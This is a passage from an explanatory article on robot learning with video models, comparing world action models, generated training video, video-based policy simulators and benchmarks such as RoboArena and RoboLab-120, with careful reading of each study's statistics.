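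### Twenty minutes of video, thirty minutes of play

DreamZero can also learn from video without commands. For such clips, the training program leaves out the action part of the correction. Training this way on small amounts of video raised DreamZero's progress on nine new tasks from 38.3% to 54.3% with human video and 55.4% with robot video. Each set had 72 recordings, eight per task, and the researchers mixed them in equal parts with the original AgiBot data for 10,000 more training steps.

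Ye and colleagues report a relative improvement of over 42%. In absolute terms, the gain was 16 points from human video and 17 from robot video. Each gain is only about 1.2 to 1.4 times its standard error, so neither would be convincing alone, though having two positive results helps. The original model also didn't get the 10,000 extra training steps, so part of the gain may come from longer training. Repeating those steps with only the old data would have shown whether it did.

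The researchers also adapted DreamZero to a different two-armed robot, the YAM, using 55 recordings totaling about 30 minutes. The robot could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in those recordings, such as a pumpkin, a teddy bear and a paper bag. DreamZero presumably needed so little data because it only had to learn how the YAM's commands relate to the movements in the video. The YAM also has two-fingered grippers like the AgiBot's, so this change was easier than switching from grippers to NEO's hands would be. The researchers tested only variations on picking and placing.

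DreamZero is still weak at tasks that need sub-centimeter precision, such as putting a key in a lock. Its memory holds only 6.6 seconds, so a robot that searches a drawer for ten seconds could forget what it saw at the start. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a longer memory or a second model that plans the steps.

### From 5.7 seconds to 0.15

The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds on one GPU to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. That is 3.6 seconds of computing per second of movement, compared with 2.4 for 1X's January system, which used several GPUs. Ye and colleagues then made DreamZero 38 times faster, so each prediction takes about 0.15 seconds.

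Part of the gain came from splitting the work between two GPUs. Like many generators, DreamZero runs the network twice in each cleanup step, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the result follows the instruction more closely. Two GPUs can do these runs at the same time. The direction in which the network moves the noisy video often barely changes between steps, so DreamZero also reuses the previous direction and runs the network about four times instead of 16. Together with more efficient software, a faster chip and less precise arithmetic, these changes made DreamZero about 17 times faster and brought the time down to 0.35 seconds.

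For the rest, the network had to produce good commands after a single cleanup step, when the video is still mostly noise. The ordinary version had never practiced this, because in training the video and the commands always had the same proportion of noise. In a final round of training, the researchers therefore made the video much noisier than the commands. They set its position between pure noise (*t* = 0) and clean video (*t* = 1) to

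*t* = 1 − *η*, with *η* drawn from a Beta(7, 1) distribution

Most values of *η* are close to 1, and their average is 7/8. The average *t* is therefore 1/8, so the video is seven-eighths noise on average, while the commands still get every proportion of noise equally often. This trains the network to predict the right commands from very noisy video.

When clearing a table, ordinary DreamZero made 83% progress with four steps and 52% with one. The specially trained version, DreamZero-Flash, made 74% with one. According to the paper's introduction, the 38-fold speed-up came without a loss of performance, but 74% is 9 points below the four-step result. With ten attempts per version, the drop could be chance, but the test is also too small to show that there was no loss.

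DreamZero's published rate of 7 Hz counts predictions, while LingBot-VA 2.0's 225 Hz counts commands. DreamZero produces 48 commands every 0.15 seconds, so its command rate would be about 320 Hz. The robot also doesn't have to finish a chunk before it responds. It keeps moving while the model works from the latest image, and switches to the new commands when they are ready. It could therefore react to a slipping glass in roughly 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, plus the time its motors need.

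A video model of the size 1X uses can therefore work in a closed loop, and 1X's 12-second delay was an engineering problem. However, DreamZero needs two GB200 data-center chips to reach 7 Hz, so a home robot running it would need a fast and reliable connection to a data center. VLAs can exceed 20 Hz on consumer hardware.

### Actions as extra frames

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), another NVIDIA project, stores commands in the same format as video, so it doesn't need the new inputs and outputs that DreamZero added for them.

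Cosmos Policy inserts extra latent frames among the compressed grids that represent a video's pictures. One of these extra frames holds the robot's next commands, and the model fills it in by removing noise, as it does for any other frame. For example, 16 commands for 14 joints make 224 numbers. A latent frame of 28 × 28 positions with 16 numbers each holds 12,544 numbers, so 56 copies of the commands fit in it. When the model has finished, the program averages the copies to get one set of commands.

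The model needs no new parts and can use what it has already learned about how one frame leads to another. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, *Cosmos Policy* reports an average success rate of 67.1% after 50 demonstrations per task. Video Policy, an earlier system that also started from a video model, reached 66.0% with 300 demonstrations per task. The two systems differ in other ways, so the extra frames may not be the only reason Cosmos Policy needed fewer demonstrations.

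Additional latent frames hold a prediction of what the cameras will see after the movement and a score for how promising that outcome is. To plan, the model proposes several sets of commands, predicts the outcome of each and scores it, and the robot carries out the set with the best score. 1X's test with eight videos of a tissue box needed this kind of scoring, which 1X left for future work.

Planning works only if the model can predict failure. Demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained only on them tends to predict that a poor grasp will succeed. After the researchers trained the model further on recordings of the robot's own attempts, it predicted the results more accurately and planned better. 1X would probably need to record NEO's failed attempts too.

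### Praxis-1, an open model from a video company

Runway, a New York company known for its video generators, announced a robot model called Praxis-1 on September 30, 2026, and released it on November 11. It predicts video and actions together, like DreamZero, and has 27 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of those parameters in each calculation. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone download the model, adapt it and sell products that use it. It runs on hardware ranging from data-center GPUs to the Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot.

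Runway's main result comes from RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark of 120 household tasks in simulation. The benchmark's designers tested policies trained on real DROID recordings, so that none could gain from practice in the simulator. Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts and π0.5 in 28.0%. NVIDIA's leaderboard breaks down the results, apparently by difficulty. The table compares Praxis-1 with FLUX 3 Action, the next model on the leaderboard, and a policy based on NVIDIA's Cosmos 3.

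| Difficulty | Attempts | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 640 | 300 | 314 | 260 |
| Moderate | 390 | 187 | 153 | 138 |
| Complex | 170 | 68 | 48 | 43 |
| All | 1,200 | 555 | 515 | 441 |

Praxis-1's overall lead over FLUX 3 Action is 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points, so it could be due to chance. But Praxis-1 seems to be better at the harder tasks. It leads by almost 10 points on the moderate and complex tasks together, more than three times the standard error, while FLUX 3 Action does slightly better on the simple ones.

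Runway calls Praxis-1 the best world action model on the leaderboard and says it beats every open-weight VLA. Praxis-1 ranks fifth, but both claims can be true because the four entries above it may belong to neither group. Runway's other comparison is less impressive because it uses a policy from 2022. After further training on data from Google's RT-1 robot, which was new to the model, Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of attempts in a simulator called SimplerEnv, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy.

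Three companies have run Praxis-1 on their own robots: Noble Machines on a humanoid with legs, Standard Bots on an industrial arm, and Ultra on a two-armed packing station. The only partner results with numbers come from Noble Machines. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Robot Report's coverage, says the humanoid learned from half an hour of examples to pick up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container. It succeeded in all 15 attempts. It also cleared a messy pile of unfamiliar planks in six of ten attempts.

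With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 31% to 83%. Still, the drop from the neat task to the messy one would matter to a warehouse. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, questions whether such models will hold up when unexpected contact makes the real scene differ from the predicted one. A shifting pile of planks is a fairly good test of that.

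Runway also tested how much web video contributes, which 1X did not. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on either web video or video of teleoperated robots, before final training on a robot task. The models trained on web video placed objects an average of 16.1 centimeters from the target, and those trained on robot video averaged 16.0 centimeters. Runway concludes that web video is as good as robot video for this first stage of training, and that more of it would make better policies.

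The match is encouraging for 1X, because web video is much easier to get. But an error of 16 centimeters would put a cup beside its saucer, and two methods that both work badly can score the same yet differ in a finished product. The chart covers roughly ten to a thousand hours of video, far less than the web-scale collections used to train models like Wan. The test also measured only placement accuracy, so it is weak evidence about tasks like ironing or scrubbing.

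### Stopping partway through the video

A video generator uses many of its cleanup steps on details a robot doesn't need, such as the pattern on a tea towel it has to pick up. *mimic-video* (2025) describes a system that starts to generate a video of the task but doesn't finish it. A smaller network, the action decoder, converts the video model's internal numbers at that point into commands. It does the same job as 1X's IDM, but works from an unfinished plan that can't be watched as a clip.

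Compared with standard VLAs, mimic-video needed about a tenth of the robot data to reach the same performance and learned about twice as fast. This comparison shows the value of starting from a video model but doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early.

LingBot-VA performed just as well in simulation when it skipped the last part of the cleanup. DreamZero performed much worse with a single cleanup step, but training on noisier video recovered about two-thirds of the loss. A robot can apparently act almost as well without the fine detail, and can manage without most of the picture if its network was trained to.

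mimic-video has another limitation. Its video model takes a single camera view, so the camera has to stay in one place and can't see behind objects. *mimic-video* recommends models that handle several views, which would also help with the distance errors that 1X found. The researchers also hadn't yet trained one large model for many kinds of robot.

### Using video only in training

*Fast-WAM* (2026) tests whether a robot benefits from predicting the future while it works, or only from having learned to predict it. Its system learns to predict video and actions in training but generates no video when the robot is running. Instead, the video model processes the current image once, and an action network produces commands from the result.

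Fast-WAM takes about 190 milliseconds to produce its commands, while comparable systems that generate the future video first take roughly 590 to 800. DreamZero found that leaving out the video hardly made its model faster, because the same large network still had to run in every cleanup step. Fast-WAM avoids this by running the large network once and using only the action network for the repeated steps.

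In simulation and on real robots, Fast-WAM did about as well as versions that predicted the future before acting. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. *Fast-WAM* suggests that video prediction may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it during training. If that were true in general, 1X's 11 seconds of video generation would be mostly wasted.

*iWAM* (November 2026) found an important exception when it compared Fast-WAM with a version that generates video of the future and then infers the actions, as 1X's system does. The two performed equally well under conditions similar to their training, but Fast-WAM did much worse on new tasks and in new environments. The video model could still predict what should happen in an unfamiliar scene, but Fast-WAM's action network received only features of the current image and made poor use of that ability.

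The two results are compatible if generating the future matters mainly in unfamiliar situations. A robot that has practiced putting cups on a shelf can go straight from the image to the movement. When it is asked to iron for the first time, it has no practiced movement to use, but a generated video would at least show the iron moving across the cloth. Because 1X wants NEO to do tasks it has never practiced, the company has a better reason than most to spend computation on generating the full video.

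*iWAM* tries to get the benefit of video generation without the delay. It argues that an action depends on only some of the information in a finished video, such as where the hand goes and when it closes, so the researchers train a network to supply that information in a single pass instead of the many steps of video generation. They compare the choice between one pass and many steps to language models, which also handle unfamiliar problems better when they use more computation for each answer. A robot could then reserve full video generation for cases where the single-pass prediction seems uncertain, though it would need a reliable way to recognize them.

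### Predicting features or a single goal image

Being-H0.7 also predicts the future, but as a short list of numbers instead of pictures. It has a set of slots, called latent queries, between the part of the network that processes images and the part that outputs actions. In training, one branch of the network fills the slots from the current scene, and a second branch also uses what happened next. Training pushes the two sets of numbers toward each other, so the first branch learns to anticipate the future information given to the second. Only the first branch runs on the robot.

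The two branches could also agree by giving the same numbers for every scene, which would meet the training objective but give the robot no information about the scene. Researchers call this collapse, and Being-H0.7 has an extra training rule to prevent it. A video model doesn't have this problem because its predictions have to match real frames.

*Being-H0.7* (2026) reports tests on three kinds of robot, with 12 tasks that included catching a fast-rolling ball, pouring into a moving container and hammering a nail. The system outperformed the others tested in all five categories of ability. A robot following a five-second plan from 1X's January system would almost certainly miss the ball. But the paper's comparisons are between whole systems that differ in more than their use of pictures, so they don't show what Being-H0.7 loses by leaving out the pixels.

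A definite drawback of not finishing the video is that nobody can watch the prediction. When NEO picked up the whole tissue box, 1X could see the mistake in the generated clip before the robot moved. A developer couldn't spot that mistake in a list of numbers, and a person couldn't choose the best of eight such lists.

*LaWAM*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, takes a middle course by predicting the features that a separate, pretrained image network would extract from a future picture. Because that network doesn't change during training, the prediction has a fixed target, which makes collapse less of a problem. LaWAM succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on the RoboTwin benchmark, about the same as LingBot-VA's 92%, which suggests that leaving out the pixels lowers success little on simulated tasks of this kind. Its reported 24-fold speed advantage holds only against slow picture-generating systems.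 LaWAM takes 187 milliseconds per chunk, so the slower system must have taken about 4.5 seconds. DreamZero now takes 150 milliseconds, though on much more powerful chips.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that can receive goal images, rather than a full video, along with its written instruction. A world model generates these images, which show how the scene should look a little later, for example with the ketchup bottle in the fridge. The VLA works out the movements. The VLA also takes labels for how well and how quickly a task was done, so it can learn from recordings of clumsy attempts and still aim for a good performance when it runs.

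A goal image takes much less compute to generate than a video, and the VLA can keep using it while reacting to new camera images. It can also show some details that a text instruction leaves out, such as which shelf the bottle belongs on. However, it shows where things should end up, not how to get them there. That matters little for the ketchup, but a plate can look almost the same before and after the first few strokes of a sponge. The VLA must have learned the scrubbing movement from its own training data, whereas 1X hopes to get the movements for new tasks from video. 1X also couldn't simply give its IDM a goal image instead of a clip, because the IDM compares frames about half a second apart and a goal image leaves out everything NEO does to reach the goal.

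## Generated video as training data and as a test ground

Engineers can generate videos beforehand so that a home robot doesn't have to wait for a video model. They can train an ordinary policy on the clips, or use a video model to predict how a policy would perform before they try it on a real robot.

### Fifty clips for each new task

NVIDIA's DreamGen project took the first approach. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, trained a humanoid's policy on generated videos of tasks that no operator had demonstrated. For these tests, they adapted their video model with only 2,884 recordings of the robot, a Fourier GR1, picking things up and putting them down in one lab. The method has four steps:

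1. The researchers fine-tune a video model, usually Wan 2.1, on recordings of the robot. They leave the original network as it is and train a small set of additional numbers, which helps the model keep what it learned from internet video.
2. They photograph the scene with the objects in different places and write an instruction. The model generates a clip from each photo.
3. An IDM infers the commands from pairs of frames, in overlapping windows, much as 1X's does.
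4. They train an ordinary policy on the clips and the inferred commands. Here it was GR00T N1, a VLA that had already trained on other robot data.

The researchers generated 50 clips for each of 14 new behaviors in the familiar lab and trained a VLA on them. The robot's average score was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% when the same VLA was trained on the real pick-and-place recordings instead. They also tested 13 tasks in new places, seven of which needed new behaviors. The average score was 28.5%, compared with zero when the VLA was trained on the real recordings. The paper gives a total of 22 new behaviors, but its results list 14 in the lab and seven in new places, with watering flowers in both groups.

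These scores include partial credit, and each is an average of ten attempts. The table shows some of the results from the familiar lab.

| Task | Needed for full credit | Real pick-and-place data | Generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a keyboard | Pressing it | 0% | 90% |
| Water flowers | Pouring | 50% | 95% |
| Pour water | Pouring | 40% | 55% |
| Use a vacuum | A sweeping motion | 0% | 55% |
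| Iron a shirt | Pressing the shirt | 0% | 20% |
| Close a lunchbox | Closing it | 0% | 10% |

The robot got half a point for grasping the iron, so its 20% score could mean that it pressed the shirt in two of ten attempts, or that it grasped the iron in four and never pressed the shirt. A robot that always picked up the watering bottle but never poured would score 50%. The generated clips clearly taught the robot something, but the 43.2% score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task.

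Generated clips also helped when the researchers had a few real demonstrations of a task, though adding real demonstrations helped more. On hammering, wiping, folding and stacking, the GR1 averaged 37% after training on 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task. Adding 300 generated clips per task raised the average to about 46%, while using all 100 real demonstrations per task raised it to 69%.

A larger test in a simulated kitchen gave a similar result. Adding 240,000 generated clips to 7,200 existing demonstrations raised the success rate from 49.6% to 57.6%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 2,400 to 7,200, with no generated clips, had raised it by 17.5 points. Generating the clips took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes per clip.

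Jang and colleagues replayed the inferred commands on a simulated GR1 and found that most of the problems came from the videos rather than the IDM. Better video models should therefore improve the method, as they should for 1X.

### Before the request or after it

1X's January system has nearly the same ingredients as DreamGen, including robot data that is mostly picking and placing. The main difference is when the video is generated. NEO waits 12 seconds for each five-second plan, while the GR1 doesn't wait because DreamGen generates its videos before the robot acts. The GR1's policy also takes in new camera images between action chunks, so it can at least detect that a glass has slipped, although clips of successful attempts may not have taught it how to respond.

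Training on generated clips, however, requires someone to think of the task in advance. If clips of the GR1 took as much GPU time to generate as those of the simulated kitchen, 50 of them would occupy one GPU for about 17 hours, and the policy would still have to train on them. That makes sense for a chore like loading a dishwasher, which thousands of customers want every day, but not for a request that one customer makes once. The clips for new places also started from photos the researchers had taken there, so a NEO owner would have to send pictures of the kitchen and wait for an updated policy.

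Bad videos also affect the two methods differently. When NEO follows a single clip that shows it lifting the whole tissue box, the attempt fails. One such clip does much less damage when it is among 50 used to train a policy. But if the distance to the box is wrong in most of the clips, the policy will learn the same error.

1X could combine the methods by having NEO follow a generated video to attempt an unfamiliar task, then training a faster policy on recordings of the successful attempts.

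### The 1XWM simulator

The 1XWM simulator shares a name with the January system but does the opposite job. It starts from movements and predicts their result, even if the result is unwanted. In one example, 1X gave the simulator the commands for grasping a mug, but no information that there was a mug. The generated hand followed the commands and closed on empty space. A model given the words "grab the mug" might well have added a mug to the scene.

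1X introduced the simulator in 2024 and described a newer version in June 2025. The company wanted a faster way to compare policies, because a full test of one humanoid policy in varied homes takes days to weeks and a single training run can produce dozens of candidates. The model receives a few camera frames and a list of commands, and predicts four seconds of video. It also outputs a number that estimates how well the task is going. 1X trained this estimate on recordings of its robots, labeling the last frame of a successful attempt +1, the last frame of a failed attempt −1, and earlier frames with values closer to zero.

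To measure the simulator's accuracy, 1X had it predict whether recorded attempts would succeed. On a task in which a robot moves objects between shelves, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding almost seven times as much data from a different picking task raised its accuracy to 71%.

Recordings of failure were especially important. Without them, the predictions were too optimistic, and objects in the videos sometimes moved into positions that made them easier to grasp. 1X found that failures by its own policies were the most useful, because the failures operators staged didn't resemble a policy's mistakes.

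1X also tested whether the simulator could predict which of two policies would perform better. In the real trials, EVE, the company's older wheeled robot, picked up objects and dropped them through an opening for ten minutes at a time. The operators didn't know which policy was running, a precaution 1X did not take in its January trials of NEO. The simulator correctly ranked a policy with a larger image network above one with a smaller network, and policies that received the robot's joint positions above those that didn't.

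The company describes the correlation between predictions and real results as high, but its text gives no coefficient. The published charts also can't show whether the predicted success rates were right, because 1X scored the real trials with a different formula:

score = (successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts

Dividing by the number of attempts turns the last term into a constant 0.3 for every policy, although 1X says the term rewards more frequent attempts. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, but it means that a score of 0.6 is not a 60% success rate.

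### How an inaccurate simulator can still pick a winner

1X calculates that if one policy's real success rate is 15 points higher than another's, a simulator with 70% accuracy can identify the better one 90% of the time. That sounds surprising, but it is possible with enough simulated attempts. Suppose the simulator is wrong about 30% of successes and 30% of failures, whichever policy it is testing. A policy with a real success rate *p* will then have a predicted rate of

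0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 62% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 38% of the time. The better policy still ranks higher, but a real gap of 15 points shrinks to six. If two policies with that gap both succeed about half the time, picking the better one 90% of the time takes roughly 230 simulated attempts with each, compared with about 37 on a real robot. However, simulated attempts are much cheaper, and both policies can start from exactly the same scenes.

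The calculation fails if the simulator's errors favor one policy over the other. For example, one policy might grip a cup firmly while another only touches the rim. If the simulator shows every cup rising as soon as a finger touches it, both policies will get the same score, and running more attempts won't reveal the difference.

The 1XWM simulator had trouble with unfamiliar objects. After training on too little data, it showed an air fryer's tray and body as one piece, so a simulated robot that pulled the handle dragged the whole appliance off the counter. It learned to show the parts separately after training on recordings of that air fryer. In principle, 1X could use such a simulator to choose among eight generated plans for pulling a tissue from a box, but it would first need one that could predict how tissues come out of boxes.

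### Gemini policies in a Veo-based simulator

Google DeepMind tested the same idea with many more real trials. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2 on a large robot dataset to generate what the robot's four cameras would see, given a starting image and a series of robot poses. The policy outputs its next movements, Veo predicts the resulting images, and the policy responds to them. This loop runs for eight seconds in all, and people then judge whether the attempt succeeded.

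The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks with a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They made more than 1,600 real-world attempts, including later tests. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, though they were too low.

They also used an image generator to add unfamiliar objects, toys or a colored cloth to the starting picture, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce success the most, a new background less, and an extra toy on the table the least. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, but it is based on only a few conditions.

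The generated videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar object, a banana. In another scene, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. Choromanski and colleagues reproduced these unsafe actions on the real robot with props. Finding such failures may be the best use of such a simulator, since one convincing example is enough to justify a careful real test, even if the simulator's success rates are inaccurate.

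Contact remained difficult to simulate, particularly with small objects. In one clip, a new object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling another. *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models* (2025) likewise identifies unfamiliar actions and physical realism as the main weaknesses of these simulators. Unfamiliar actions are a serious problem for testing because a bad policy is more likely to make movements that are missing from the training data.

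### Runway's correlation of 0.95

In February 2026, Runway published a similar test of its own simulator, GWM-Robotics, built from its Gen-4.5 video generator. For *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) took eight VLAs and their real results from RoboArena, a public benchmark that uses a single type of robot arm. They generated 1,450 attempts from the same starting conditions and had about ten people rate the robot's progress in each. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the real progress scores.

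With only eight policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.99. The policies also differed a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. People who watched the generated videos correctly identified the best and the worst policy, but ranked the six in between partly out of order. A robotics company would most need help with those middle comparisons, because its latest candidates are usually close in quality.

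Runway and Google DeepMind both report a second measure, mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. It then averages these gaps, so a perfect ranking scores 0. If three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average about 0.07.

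Runway's result was 0.033, which the company interprets as a negligible worst-case error between any two policies. But the measure is an average, so one swap between two policies 13 points apart would give the same result if the simulator ranked the other six correctly. Runway says the policies the simulator misordered performed similarly, so the real errors were probably smaller than 13 points.

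Chen and colleagues state that they tested the ranking of policies, not the prediction of absolute success rates. Runway repeated the 0.95 figure without that qualification when it introduced Praxis-1 in September.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, a later paper from another group, reports an even higher correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's ranking, using eight policies and 4,188 simulated attempts. It removes much of the labor by replacing the human judges with a vision-language model that has a scoring guide. The result suggests that automatic judges can be good enough to rank policies, even though they did badly at spotting usable clips in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

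### Demonstrations without a mug

A simulator that runs fast enough can also produce training data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates 15 frames a second on a single gaming GPU and stays stable for more than ten minutes. A person at an empty table moves a small control device and watches a simulated robot on a screen pick up a mug. The computer records the images and commands as it would in ordinary teleoperation. Unlike DreamGen, this method needs no IDM, because the commands come from the operator.

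The simulator is fast partly because it is small. Its images are only 128 × 128 pixels, and each task has its own model, trained on about 600 recordings of the real robot playing with the objects. To limit drift, the researchers add a little noise to the earlier frames during training, so the model learns to continue from imperfect images like the ones it generates.

They then trained several policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either all simulated or all real, and tested them on the real robot. One policy averaged 87.9% with simulated data and 90.3% with real data. A second averaged 76.2% and 73.6%. π0.5 averaged 73.1% and 88.8%, the largest difference the researchers report. They call the simulated data comparable in quality to real data, which is fair for the first two policies but generous for π0.5. Each score comes from only ten attempts per task, so some of π0.5's gap may be due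 to chance.

The method saves robot time only if people use the simulator a lot. The 600 play recordings took one person about six hours per task and replaced only 100 demonstrations. Once those recordings exist, extra demonstrations need an operator but no robot. DreamGen's clips need neither, but their quality is less certain because no person controls the movement.

Wang and colleagues also used the simulator to test policies. On four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements each, the correlations between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The simulator slightly overestimated real performance on three of the tasks, whereas Google DeepMind's underestimated it.

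| Simulator | What the researchers compared | Correlation with real results | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1XWM simulator | Versions of several policies, on one task | "High", no figure | Not comparable |
| Veo-based simulator | One policy in changed scenes | 0.86 | Too low |
| GWM-Robotics | Eight policies | 0.95 | Not tested |
| Interactive World Simulator | Versions of four policies, on four tasks | 0.85 to 0.99 | Slightly high on three tasks |

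### Using the predictions

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a line, not whether they are equal. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on the robot, and 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in the simulator, the correlation is 1. A company could safely use the simulator's results to pick the third policy, but it would mislead customers if it told them to expect a 40% success rate, because the policy succeeds 80% of the time on the robot.

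Engineers can correct a steady bias by running a few policies on a real robot and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions. In this example, they would double every prediction. But the correction may not hold for a new task, especially one that involves a different kind of physical contact. A simulator that is accurate about moving cups could still be wrong about scrubbing them. For a home robot, the company would also need to know how often rare accidents happen, which the average scores in these studies don't measure.

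High correlations therefore justify using a simulator to narrow 50 candidates to five, then testing those five in real trials. The real trials are still necessary, partly because the simulator's errors may have inflated the highest score.

That problem becomes worse when a policy practices inside the simulator, trying movements and repeating whatever works. If cups in the simulator drift toward the hand, as objects did in 1X's early predictions, the policy will learn grasps that depend on the drift. Such practice can still help, as it did in the real-robot trials reported in *WEVO*.

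Embo, a startup that announced $110 million in funding on November 23, 2026, wants to do this on a much larger scale. It plans to pretrain one model on internet video, fine-tune it on data from its own humanoids, and have it practice motor skills in imagined scenes (Embo, 2026). So far it has described the plan and promised to share its progress. Its team worked on the Dreamer series of agents, which also learn by practicing in imagined scenes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recorded play and practice inside its world model. Obtaining diamonds takes a long series of correct actions, but Minecraft is more predictable than the physical world, where a wet glass doesn't always slip the same way.

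## How video-based policies compare with vision-language-action models

1X argues that video prepares a model for robot control better than images and text do, but it has published no test of the 1XWM policy against a VLA, so the evidence has to come from other groups. Video-based policies do better in some of their tests and VLAs do better in others, and most of the tests compare finished systems that differ in much more than their pretraining.

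### Blind trials at seven universities

Most robotics groups test their own policies, as 1X did. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe a way for outsiders to do it. They set up a network of evaluators at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm. Each comparison has four steps:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and connects them to the evaluator's robot without revealing their names.
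2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction for any task.
3. The robot attempts the task with the first policy. The evaluator then puts everything back, and the robot tries again with the second.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better policy and explains the choice.

Conditions have to match only within a pair, so the seven universities don't need to recreate the same setup. To check the method, the researchers also ran all seven policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the paired trials matched this full test more closely than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did.

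Software then turns the preferences into ratings, much as in chess. On the usual scale, the chance that policy A beats policy B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

*p*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

According to NVIDIA's guide, DreamZero had a RoboArena rating of 1750 in April 2026, and π0.5 had 1622. If RoboArena uses the usual Elo scale, the 128-point lead means that DreamZero would win about 68% of the comparisons that have a winner (1 / (1 + 10^−0.32)). The guide doesn't give the number of comparisons behind the ratings. If the lead came from 100 decided comparisons between the two, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 60 to 200 points.

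Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. A policy could therefore win without finishing the task, and even the top-rated policy could fail most of the time.

DreamZero's lead is impressive because its only robot data was the public DROID collection, while π0.5 had trained on a much broader mix. But DreamZero has 14 billion parameters to π0.5's 3.3 billion, so its size could explain part of the lead. DreamZero also does not lead in RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark for the same kind of arm.

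| Policy | Type | RoboArena rating, April 2026 | RoboLab-120 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | WAM | 1750 | 25.7% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 1622 | 28.0% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 1592 | 15.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 1475 | 5.0% |

NVIDIA says the two rankings correlate strongly, and the three VLAs are in the same order in both. The gap between π0.5 and DreamZero in simulation is so small that it could be due to chance. Further up the RoboLab list, VLAs and WAMs alternate. A VLA called BiMind v0.5 is just ahead of Praxis-1, with 49.2% against 46.2%. The leader, AMP1, succeeded in 86.0% of attempts, but NVIDIA lists it as an agentic language model rather than a VLA or WAM.

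RoboArena's maintainers have also seen evidence of manipulation and taken steps against it, according to *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, written in June by one of its creators (Pertsch, 2026). Some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to the undated blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* The leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons. In the post's standings, DreamZero and other WAMs were near the top, and an open VLA from the Chinese startup Spirit was competing for first place, though confidence in its ranking was low. The post concludes that there is no clear winner.

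### The same tasks with the lights changed

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well policies perform when the conditions of a familiar task change. The researchers, most of them at Huawei, used two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus uses a one-armed robot, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which they built, uses a two-armed one. Both take tasks from an existing benchmark and change one of seven things: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise, or the number of irrelevant objects on the table.

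| Condition | LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | π0.5, RoboTwin | Cosmos Policy, LIBERO | π0.5, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 92.1% | 78.4% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| Camera | 28.9% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Starting pose | 36.2% | 27.6% | 63.3% | 77.5% |
| Instruction | 87.3% | 74.4% | 81.7% | 85.6% |
| Lighting | 89.0% | 49.6% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Background | 91.3% | 71.7% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| Noise | 80.9% | 64.9% | 92.7% | 89.7% |
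| Extra objects | 87.9% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 85.7% |
| All changes | 74.2% | 58.6% | 82.2% | 85.7% |

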